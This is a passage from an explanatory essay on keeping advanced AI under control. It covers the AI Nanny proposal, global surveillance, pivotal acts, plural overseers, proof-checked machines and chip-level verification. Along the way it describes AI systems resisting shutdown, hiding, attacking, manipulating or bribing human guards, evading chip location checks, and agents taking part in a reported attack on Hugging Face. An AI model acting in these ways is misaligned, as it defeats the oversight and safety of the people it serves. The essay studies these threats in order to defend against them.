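| A strong inhibition against acts that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew beforehand | Staying acceptable |
| Openness to thoughtful people who think it has misread its goals | Correcting mistakes |
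| A duty to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | Ending its own rule |

The Nanny would also have to help end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods. Goertzel calls such a system mildly superhuman, and in 2011 he thought people could build it in a couple of decades if they really tried.

Intelligence, surveillance and robots would give the Nanny the means to control other systems. The other entries in the table are forms of motivation control over the Nanny itself, so they work only if it really has the goals listed.

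The rule about majorities is a rough version of the human-compatible options, and it doesn't protect everyone. Suppose the Nanny can stop a dangerous factory only by poisoning a valley and killing the 10,000 people who live there. A large majority of the world's population might accept that. The goals can also conflict. If most people oppose closing a chip factory that is helping to build a rival AI, the Nanny has to break either the rule about majorities or its duty to prevent threatening technologies. Goertzel doesn't rank the goals, though he presents the list as a simplified sketch.

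He was confident that the Nanny would notice anyone building something smarter than itself, and compared it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. Unlike chimps, though, people with powerful AI tools might be able to build something smarter than their supervisor, and the Nanny would have to recognise the project while it was still weak enough to stop.

### Watching everyone

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) examines the surveillance that such an overseer would need. Its hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governance becomes much stronger. For example, someone might discover an easy way to destroy a city with materials that anyone can buy. If even one person in a million wanted to use it and the threat of punishment could not deter them, there would be thousands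 of attackers.

Bostrom argues that a general defence requires two things the world lacks. Each state would need an almost perfectly reliable way to stop individuals and small groups from committing the worst crimes. States would also need a way to make one another cooperate, because a single country that refused to police its citizens could endanger everyone. He notes that one dominant superpower could in theory impose this on the rest.

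Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around their neck. He gives it the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police.

He calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many crimes.

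The number of officers needed depends on the rate of false alarms. If the AI wrongly flags each person once a year and each check takes five minutes, the system needs about 230,000 officers working eight-hour days. If it flags each person once a week, it needs about 12 million. A world willing to spend $1.1 trillion a year could probably pay that many.

However, the tags would monitor people, so they would reveal an AI's plans only while it needed people to assemble its machines or run its errands. Bostrom expects strong surveillance of the physical world to extend to computers, since cameras could record whatever people typed and read. But an AI doesn't need a keyboard or a screen, so an overseer would also need sensors in data centres and automated factories.

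Nobody could build a reliable system of this kind overnight, and a new threat might give only days of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch the system on. He gives no overall verdict on whether to build it, and says almost nothing about the disadvantages because he considers them well known. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that anyone looking for new advantages of stronger governance should look for new disadvantages too.

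### One decisive act

An overseer would first have to become dominant, perhaps through what writers on AI safety call a pivotal act. This is a single decisive step that changes the world's course, such as stopping everyone else from building dangerous AI. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* explains that the definition is narrow because people are otherwise tempted to stretch the term to cover any useful contribution. The usual example is melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI, but that would not be enough unless something also prevented people from making new ones.

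People might need a pivotal act even if alignment succeeds. Suppose developers learn to build AIs that reliably follow their owners' instructions. If nobody stops these AIs from spreading, more and more owners will have one that can improve itself. Any owner could order their AI to hide, build its own factories, become more capable and attack. If whoever attacks first is likely to win, even an owner who prefers peace has a reason to strike before others do.

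The danger grows quickly with the number of owners. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of ordering an attack in any year, independently of the others. With five owners, the chance of ten years without an attack is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61 per cent. With 100 owners, it is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.004 per cent.

Nuclear weapons are a partly reassuring comparison, since nine countries have them and deterrence has held so far. If more countries had them, deterrence might be stronger, because the others could unite against an attacker. But deterrence works only if enough of those countries survive the attack and know who was responsible, which a hidden AI could make difficult.

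There is also a tension in the argument. If one attacker can defeat everybody else, the first group with a safe AI could presumably carry out a pivotal act. If no group is strong enough for that, an attacker may not be strong enough to win either. One answer is that a pivotal act might be possible but kill many people, so responsible owners would put it off and the first to act might be the most reckless.

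Critch (2022) argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that an AI company does harm merely by planning to shut down all its rivals by force, for example by hacking their computers or sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other organisations would stop cooperating with it, and its own staff would begin to suspect one another of disloyalty. Rivals who learned of the plan would fear for their property and perhaps their safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. If the company did build a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

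Critch agrees that AI could cause human extinction, and that someone will probably build an unsafe system if the world lets every project continue. He denies that the first company with a safe AI must therefore stop the others itself. It could show its most surprising results to influential outsiders, who could help bring in regulation. He also thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulse devices that need no nuclear explosion, but he doesn't want AI companies planning to build them. In a later post, *Pivotal Outcomes and Pivotal Processes*, he suggests that many people and institutions could change the world's course together. This would take more coordination but involve less extreme risk.

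One defender of pivotal acts replied that governments have not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses dangerous new abilities, even though people already understand and fear plagues. He thought a single group was far more likely to succeed than an agreement between governments, even after allowing for the reactions Critch describes. Critch answered that the defender was still judging the act apart from the years of planning leading up to it.

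The political response in 2026 partly supports each side. The attack on Hugging Face quickly led to a kill-switch bill in the US Congress, much as Critch would expect, but such proposals then met resistance there and in Britain.

Another reader asked what the company would do the day after it melted the chips. Governments would treat it as an enemy and start rebuilding their factories. To stop them, the company would need to defeat or persuade every major power, in effect becoming a world government. Building an AI that could do all that safely might be nearly as hard as building one that people could trust completely.

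### Could people build it safely?

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon make a similar objection to the Nanny. They think that making it safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully friendly AI, as TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg report in *Nanny AI*. Anyone who had solved those problems could build the friendly AI instead.

Goertzel answers that the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals the same while it redesigns itself to become vastly more intelligent. The Nanny would not redesign itself in this way, so its builders could avoid that problem. This is reasonable, but the builders would still have to state the right goals and make sure the AI had them.

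Even stating the goals is hard. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes how a machine designed to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible might alter people's brains so that they wanted only things that were easy to provide. A Nanny that avoided acts people would oppose could similarly make people less inclined to oppose anything.

Goertzel expected the first advanced AIs to have explicit goals that programmers could write down. He accepted that the problem might be more serious for an AI that closely copied the brain and that its builders did not understand well. Today's leading systems learn their behaviour through training and are not copies of the brain, but they resemble that case because their developers understand much of the result poorly.

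He also saw no reason for the Nanny to become a tyrant, since the saying that power corrupts is about human psychology. He dismissed the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that AIs will seek resources and power because he thought it applies mainly to AIs competing with equals. On Sotala and Yampolskiy's broader reading of the argument, resources and survival help with almost any goal, whether or not there are competitors. A Nanny with no desire for power might therefore still resist being switched off, because it could no longer prevent dangerous technologies.

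### Mistakes without a second chance

If one of many overseers makes a serious mistake, the others may be able to correct it, but a dominant overseer has no equal that could correct its mistakes. Goertzel imagines someone noticing a fatal flaw in the Nanny shortly after people switch it on, when it is too late to undo the mistake, and he offers no remedy.

He does propose some safeguards. People would test the Nanny before giving it much power, and it would listen to those who thought it had misunderstood its goals. He concedes that it might also misunderstand the instruction to listen.

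Even a small yearly risk adds up over a 200-year term. If the chance of an uncorrectable mistake is 1 per cent a year, the Nanny has about a 13 per cent chance of finishing without one. For a 90 per cent chance, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 1,900.

Goertzel mainly argues that people should compare the Nanny with the alternatives. If a world without one faced a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, it would have less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting 200 years. Even a poor Nanny would then be an improvement. But nobody knows the real figures, and without a Nanny, people could still change course if the risk turned out to be higher than they thought.

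### Capture and lock-in

The overseer might work as designed but serve the wrong people. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that advanced AI could give whoever controls it overwhelming military, economic or political power. The Nanny's builders might add a secret command that makes it obey only them. Goertzel replies that this would be dangerous for the builders, because others who suspected it might capture and torture them for the password. That gives the builders a reason to avoid suspicion, but the danger exists whenever people suspect a password, even if there isn't one. His better suggestion is to develop the Nanny through an open, international and democratic process.

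Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to give permission before a surveillance system can operate. Suppose five parties each hold a key, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt and a separate 5 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If any one key is enough, the chance that corrupt keyholders can misuse the system is about 23 per cent. If all five are needed, misuse is extremely unlikely, but the chance of getting every key in an emergency is only 77 per cent. If three are needed, the chances of misuse and of failing in an emergency are each about 0.1 per cent.

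Shared keys can therefore protect well against corrupt officials if the keyholders are independent. They protect much less against an AI that can operate the system without the keys or deceive all five keyholders at once.

Even honest controllers could lock in their own values. Bostrom warns that a harmful ideology or interest group might capture a world government and never let anyone try a better system. Surveillance would make this worse, since people with unpopular beliefs would have nowhere to discuss them in private. A dominant overseer assigned to protect the laws of 1826 would have protected slavery in much of the world.

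Goertzel tries to prevent this by limiting the Nanny's term. His rule about majorities would also let the Nanny follow changes in public opinion, unless it influenced that opinion itself. But he suggests people could relaunch it after 200 years if they still didn't know how to proceed safely. In a second article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he considers a Nanny that holds back the Singularity forever. The term limit would therefore work only if the Nanny were willing to leave, because it would have spent two centuries suppressing every technology that could force it out.

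In a different defence, Bostrom argues that a careful surveillance project begun in a calm period might make tyranny less likely, because it could take the place of a hasty and less well-meaning one set up during a crisis. He also says his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. But a later government might use the same cameras for other purposes.

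### Several overseers instead of one

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that anyone who could control a dominant AI should use that ability to avoid creating one. If designers can give a single AI safe goals, they can presumably also stop it from taking over. They could then distribute the same technology to many parties with different aims, so that no AI could dominate.

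Peterson and colleagues take as their model a constitution with checks and balances. The founders of the United States could not write down what was best for everyone, so they mainly tried to prevent tyranny. Peterson and colleagues want AI designers to concentrate on avoiding the worst outcomes in the same way. They accept that checks and balances slow decisions, which could be a serious drawback for an overseer that may have only minutes to act.

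For physical defence, they adapt Drexler's active shield into a network of automated watchers that also watch one another. If one malfunctioned, the others would act against it immediately. The watchers would keep most of what they saw secret, even from people, and reveal it only when it met conditions everyone had agreed on beforehand. This would protect privacy much better than Bostrom's neck tags, but people would have to describe the dangerous activities in advance. The network would also need computers that attackers could not break into.

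Once in place, the network would have an effective monopoly on force. It would resemble a singleton in that nobody could escape its rules. The main difference is that no single party would control it.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a group of cooperating AIs that restrains selfish ones. It would need less central control than a Nanny, but its members would have to agree on which AIs to restrain and be willing to use their resources to do it. A member that left the fighting to the others could save its resources and end up stronger than them.

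| Arrangement | Relative strength it needs | What it needs to be true about collusion |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant overseer | It is stronger than everyone else combined and nobody catches up | It does not side with a dangerous AI or a small group of people |
| Cooperating AIs that restrain selfish ones | Together they are stronger than the selfish AIs, and no member can defeat the rest | They work together to enforce limits but not to exploit people |
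| Decentralised defence | No party can dominate, and the watchers can survive a surprise attack | Too few watchers conspire to defeat the others |

Whether several overseers are safer than one depends partly on the offence-defence balance. Suppose there are ten equally strong overseers, each with a 10 per cent chance of being untrustworthy, and the untrustworthy ones always join forces to attack the rest. If each attacker can defeat k defenders, m attackers win when k × m is greater than 10 − m.

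| Defenders that one attacker can defeat (k) | Untrustworthy overseers needed to win | Chance that there are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.015% |
| 3 | 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 2 | 26% |

A single overseer has a 10 per cent chance of being untrustworthy. Ten overseers are far safer than one when attack and defence are equally easy, but only slightly safer when an attacker can defeat three defenders. When an attacker can defeat five, ten overseers are more dangerous than one, because there are more that might be untrustworthy.

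These figures assume that each overseer's trustworthiness is independent of the others'. If all ten are copies of the same model, they may all be untrustworthy together, and the chance returns to 10 per cent in every row. A Nanny that controlled cameras and robots all over the world would probably consist of many copies of one model, so it would have the disadvantages of a single mind even if it looked like a large organisation.

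Peterson and colleagues quote Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, who said in 2015 that many AIs would probably work to stop the occasional bad actor. OpenAI's agents did the opposite in the attack on Hugging Face, but they were not the diverse group that Altman or Peterson and colleagues had in mind. A fairer test would use AIs from different developers, with different goals and something to gain by reporting one another.

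A plural defence is also vulnerable before it is ready. Peterson and colleagues want all parties to switch on their parts of the network at the same moment, so that nobody has to trust a rival to go second. But each side would have working designs by then, and one might finish early and attack. Even a country that wanted peace could strike first for fear that another would. Peterson and colleagues say they see no simple answer.

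## Can limits be built into hardware and proofs instead of policed?

Rival countries building a shared defence network would have less reason to fear an early start if its machines could not run without permission from every side. Such a limit works like the bars in Carlsmith's comparison of guards and bars. It makes a breach impossible or too hard to be worth attempting, so no overseer has to notice one, understand it and respond in time.

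### Proofs that no AI can fake

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building such limits from mathematical proofs, because no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or break the laws of physics. A machine could therefore accept jobs from an untrusted AI, as long as it runs only those that come with a proof that they obey the machine's safety rules.

This avoids a contest of wits because proofs are much harder to find than to check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding a valid one can take enormous effort. A checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones. A checker for Metamath, a computer language for writing mathematics, can be written in 300 lines of code and handle proofs from all of mainstream mathematics. People would need to understand the rules and the checker, but not the proof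 or the AI that found it. Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI write the program and its proof, but not the checker.

They would put checkers in many kinds of machine. In one of their examples, terrorists use an AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA and spread it with drones. The chips running the AI, the laboratory's equipment and the drones would each need a separate proof of safety before they worked, so the plot could fail at any stage.

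### A laboratory machine that needs a proof

A DNA synthesiser builds strands of DNA from four chemical letters. Suppose a laboratory wants to improve a useful enzyme whose gene is 1,000 letters long. The synthesiser has a simplified safety rule that every strand it makes must differ in at least 100 places from each gene on a list of dangerous genes.

The laboratory's AI writes a program that changes up to three letters of the enzyme's gene, choosing them according to earlier results. The program could make any of about 4.5 billion strands, and nobody knows beforehand which ones it will pick. A short proof covers them all:

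1. The original gene differs from every gene on the list in at least 400 places.
2. The program changes at most three letters.
3. Each change can remove at most one difference.
4. Every strand therefore differs from each listed gene in at least 397 places, which is more than 100.

A secure chip in the synthesiser checks the proof, and only then switches on the pumps that deliver the chemicals. If the AI had hidden an instruction to copy a dangerous gene, the second line would be false and the AI could not prove it. The chip rejects any job without a valid proof, so it never has to work out what an arbitrary program will do, which is impossible in general.

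An attacker might bypass the chip by connecting the pumps to a battery. Tegmark and Omohundro would fit sensors that detect tampering and erase the cryptographic keys the machine needs to run. They acknowledge that someone who cannot misuse the synthesiser could still disable it by setting off the sensors. An attacker could also alter the chip before it reaches the laboratory. They describe a known attack in which a hidden component stores a little charge each time the chip runs a rare instruction, and eventually gives the attacker access.

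"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling very capable AI. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a powerful AI may find that way. But a system can be safe even if nobody has found the proof, because the shortest one may be too long to find. The argument also applies to a mathematical description of the system, and a real machine can fail in ways the description leaves out.

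### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader framework. (Tegmark and Omohundro are among its 17 authors.) A guaranteed safe system has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification, as far as the world model is correct.

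In the synthesiser, the world model describes how commands become strands of DNA, the specification is the 100-place rule and the verifier is the proof checker. The verifier can also give a weaker guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone cannot provide enough assurance. Developers tested ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of engineering later helped reduce the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

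"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (one covering everything humans might want in every situation). The synthesiser's rule is about level 3, a handwritten rule for one limited property. A specification of all human-compatible options would have to be close to level 7, and nobody knows how to write one.

World models can be ranked on a similar scale, from no model to one that people have verified against the laws of physics. Human behavior is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do, without predicting which one they will choose, and requiring the verifier to show that the system is safe in every case. This makes the guarantee stronger, but a cautious model of a factory worker would include pressing the wrong button, so the verifier might reject many useful plans.

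The guarantee also has to allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe in the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>

after n steps. Suppose each step is an hour and ε is one in 10,000. The guarantee for a ten-hour job is about 99.9 per cent, but for a year of continuous work it is only about 42 per cent. Short jobs with fresh checks are therefore much easier to guarantee than an AI that runs a factory indefinitely.

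Critics say the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate models are possible. But a defender has to model every route an attacker might take, while the attacker needs an accurate model of only one, and I-beams and bacteria may both be predictable enough for that.

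### What researchers have built since

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to apply the framework through a programme led by Dalrymple. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a plan to give £18 million to a non-profit for the machine learning the programme would need. The agency changed course in November 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI systems had improved faster than expected, so building specialised ones was no longer the best use of the programme's effort.

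The programme now concentrates on tools that other AIs can use. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that would let large numbers of AI agents produce designs and software with proofs. ARIA has also moved its applied work towards cybersecurity, where people can often state exactly what a program should do.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a demonstration of another part of the plan. A neural network had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted its procedure as ordinary computer code, and the researchers proved that the code would add any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. Tegmark called this a toy example. Extracting everything a large language model can do would be a far bigger task. He and Omohundro expect that the powerful programs people eventually run with proofs about their behavior will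 generally not be neural networks.

These projects make proofs easier to produce, but they don't yet provide a world model that could show whether an unfamiliar strand of DNA would make people ill.

### Does the proof cover the real world?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, so a proof about a physical machine covers only a simplified description of it. His example is the Mars rover Perseverance. Engineers used formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, to rule out certain failures caused by bugs in its software. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop its computer.

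About half of all Mars missions have failed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of failure to software. If other risks stayed the same, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 to 40 per cent.

Biology is harder still. In 2022, a leading simulation of a very simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do all its damage. Dickson thinks that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating the whole body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that meeting such demands would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes verified software but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

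The defenders answer that many useful guarantees need no such simulation. In the comments below Dickson's essay, Omohundro proposes a synthesiser that makes only sequences carrying a digital signature from an authority that has approved them. The machine has to verify the signature, which is a mathematical problem, and people or other institutions decide which sequences are safe. They can withhold the signature if they aren't sure.

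This answer works for the synthesiser's lock, but it leaves the difficult judgement to whoever signs. It also blocks some useful work, because the authority will refuse harmless sequences it does not understand. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds by one of the framework's authors, drew a similar question about people from a critic, who asked how anyone could model human psychology well enough to prove that an AI would not exploit it.

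Another commenter on Dickson's essay distinguished between protecting a program and protecting everything else from it. A developer can prove that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions, or that certain attacks on it will fail. But the developer would need to know about every computer the program might contact to prove that its ordinary messages will never trigger an unknown bug in one of them. An overseer could therefore use proofs to protect its own code and locks, but would find it much harder to prove that another AI's actions are harmless.

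Rules that work for honest engineers can also fail against an adversary. Omohundro suggested putting the rules of bridge design into a form computers can check. A commenter replied that those rules produce safe bridges partly because designers want the bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a collapse could look for a design that followed every rule and still had a fatal weakness. Omohundro agreed that existing rules would not withstand such an adversary. He wants engineers to prove safety against specified kinds of attack, though the proof would still depend on people specifying the right kinds.

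Dickson asks how anyone can know that a particular machine matches the model, even if the model is good. The machine's owner may have changed the wiring, or the manufacturer may have added a hidden circuit. He concludes that proofs about physical machines would need intensive and continuous inspections. Overseers would then have less to police, but they would still have to check the mechanisms that enforce the limits.

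*On Controllability of AI* quotes Goertzel's older worry that a proof based on today's physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Omohundro considers this unlikely for ordinary machines, citing the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that known laws cover everyday events up to energies more than ten billion times those of chemical bonds. Engineers' approximations are a more immediate problem. Engineers design a pump with simplified equations instead of calculating the behaviour of all its particles, so an attacker could look for conditions where those equations fail.

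### Control through chips

Chips are a promising place to build in limits because AI cannot run without them and relatively few companies can make the best ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could use this to check one another's AI projects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, released the report more widely in 2025.

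One proposal is to track chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. A country might hide a data centre or divide the work among several small ones, but all of them would need chips from the same narrow supply chain. If only a few countries hold most of the chips, fewer governments have to agree to the checks.

| Measure | How it works | When it could be ready | Main weakness |
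|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Immediately, if governments allow access | Inspectors may not know about smuggled chips |
| Location reports | A chip answers timed signals from servers in known places | After improvements in chip security | A stolen key lets another machine answer for the chip |
| Limits on connections | Small groups of chips exchange data quickly with each other but slowly with the outside | After minor changes to existing technology | New training methods may need less communication |
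| Secure processor beside each chip | It records the chip's work and controls which other chips it can reach | One design in under two years, followed by fitting it to existing chips | A government may find a way to tamper with it |

Location reports rely on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server within ten milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to go there and back. No AI can make a more distant chip answer that quickly. But if someone copies the chip's secret key to a computer near the server, that computer can answer in its place while the chip runs somewhere else.

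The limits on connections are meant to let chips run AI models but prevent them from being used to train large ones. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a slow link to everything else. The group could answer people's questions, since text takes little data to send. It couldn't easily join thousands of other chips to train a large model, because ordinary training requires the chips to exchange huge amounts of data.

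The secure processor is a hardware-enabled mechanism, meaning a control built into or attached to the chip. Scher and Thiergart discuss a version called FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee), which could save samples of a chip's memory so that inspectors could confirm the chip was doing its declared work without learning the owner's secrets. An enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tried to open it.

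Inspectors could also check how the chips spent their time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, 360,000 are left unexplained. If a forbidden training run needs a million, the site couldn't complete one in that month, but three such sites could do it together, or one site could do it over three months. An agreement would therefore need to cover many small sites and require records to be kept for a long time.

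Scher and Thiergart conclude that, with strong political support, governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they needed to do so very soon. For now, inspectors would need far more access, because most of the technical measures require years of research. Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic about testing the AI models themselves, because the methods for measuring a model's dangerous properties are still immature, even when inspectors know they have the right model.

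Tegmark and Omohundro would go further and make chips depend on a steady supply of short-lived digital permits. If each permit lasted an hour, every chip would stop within an hour of the issuer ending the supply. The issuer could then shut chips down without the operator's cooperation. This would also give the issuer enormous power, and a failure at the issuer could halt hospitals and power companies along with the dangerous AI.

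### Switches outside the digital world

Tao wants to keep power switches outside digital control, which is a simpler, analogue safeguard. He also wants to limit the resources AI can use, and thinks his full set of controls would substantially reduce the danger, leaving mainly the risk of human error.

Engineers already know how to make a hand-operated switch, and it needs no world model or proof. But a robot could turn it, and it wouldn't stop a copy of the AI in another country.

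Analogue limits that work without a human decision are probably more useful against fast actions. For example, the pump factory's owners could install a chlorine pipe so narrow that the ventilation could always clear the gas, even with the valve fully open. The AI could then send any command to the valve without poisoning the workers. The pipe would protect them until someone replaced it or the AI found another source of poison. Engineers would also have to find a similar physical limit for each danger.

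### Old machines and persuadable people

These barriers are of little use while an attacker can buy equipment without them. Omohundro points out that people can buy DNA synthesisers without such controls for a few thousand dollars, and that a $90 computer can run a small open AI model. When one commenter imagined an AI using robots to build its own factories underground or off the planet, Omohundro agreed that hidden AIs could be a huge problem. His long-term design requires every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before that is in place to be the most dangerous.

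Limits on chips also become weaker as training methods improve. If the computing power needed to train a dangerous model halved each year, the forbidden run in the earlier example would need only 250,000 chip-hours after two years. The site's 360,000 unexplained chip-hours would then be enough for one run a month. To prevent this, inspectors would have to account for more than 96.5 per cent of the chips' time, and that share would keep rising.

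People are also a weakness. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AIs to persuade, bribe or blackmail the staff who guard dangerous equipment, so they want hardware to enforce the conditions for using it. An AI could also manipulate the person in charge of Tao's switch. Hardware can stop one bribed guard from opening a laboratory, but people still write its rules and need some way to change them. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest building a voting procedure into the hardware, so that an attacker would have to persuade many people instead of one. People can also use secure hardware carelessly. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was eight zeros for 15 years.

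Omohundro fears that governments will rebuild their infrastructure only after AI has caused large-scale destruction. Waiting would make the job much harder. Suppose the number of AI chips doubles every year, and every new one from today has a secure processor. After three years, the uncontrolled chips would make up only an eighth of the total, but there could still be as many as there are now. If the computing power needed to train a dangerous model had halved each year, those old chips could train eight times as many such models as they can today. If the controls had started three years earlier, there would be only an eighth as many uncontrolled chips to find.
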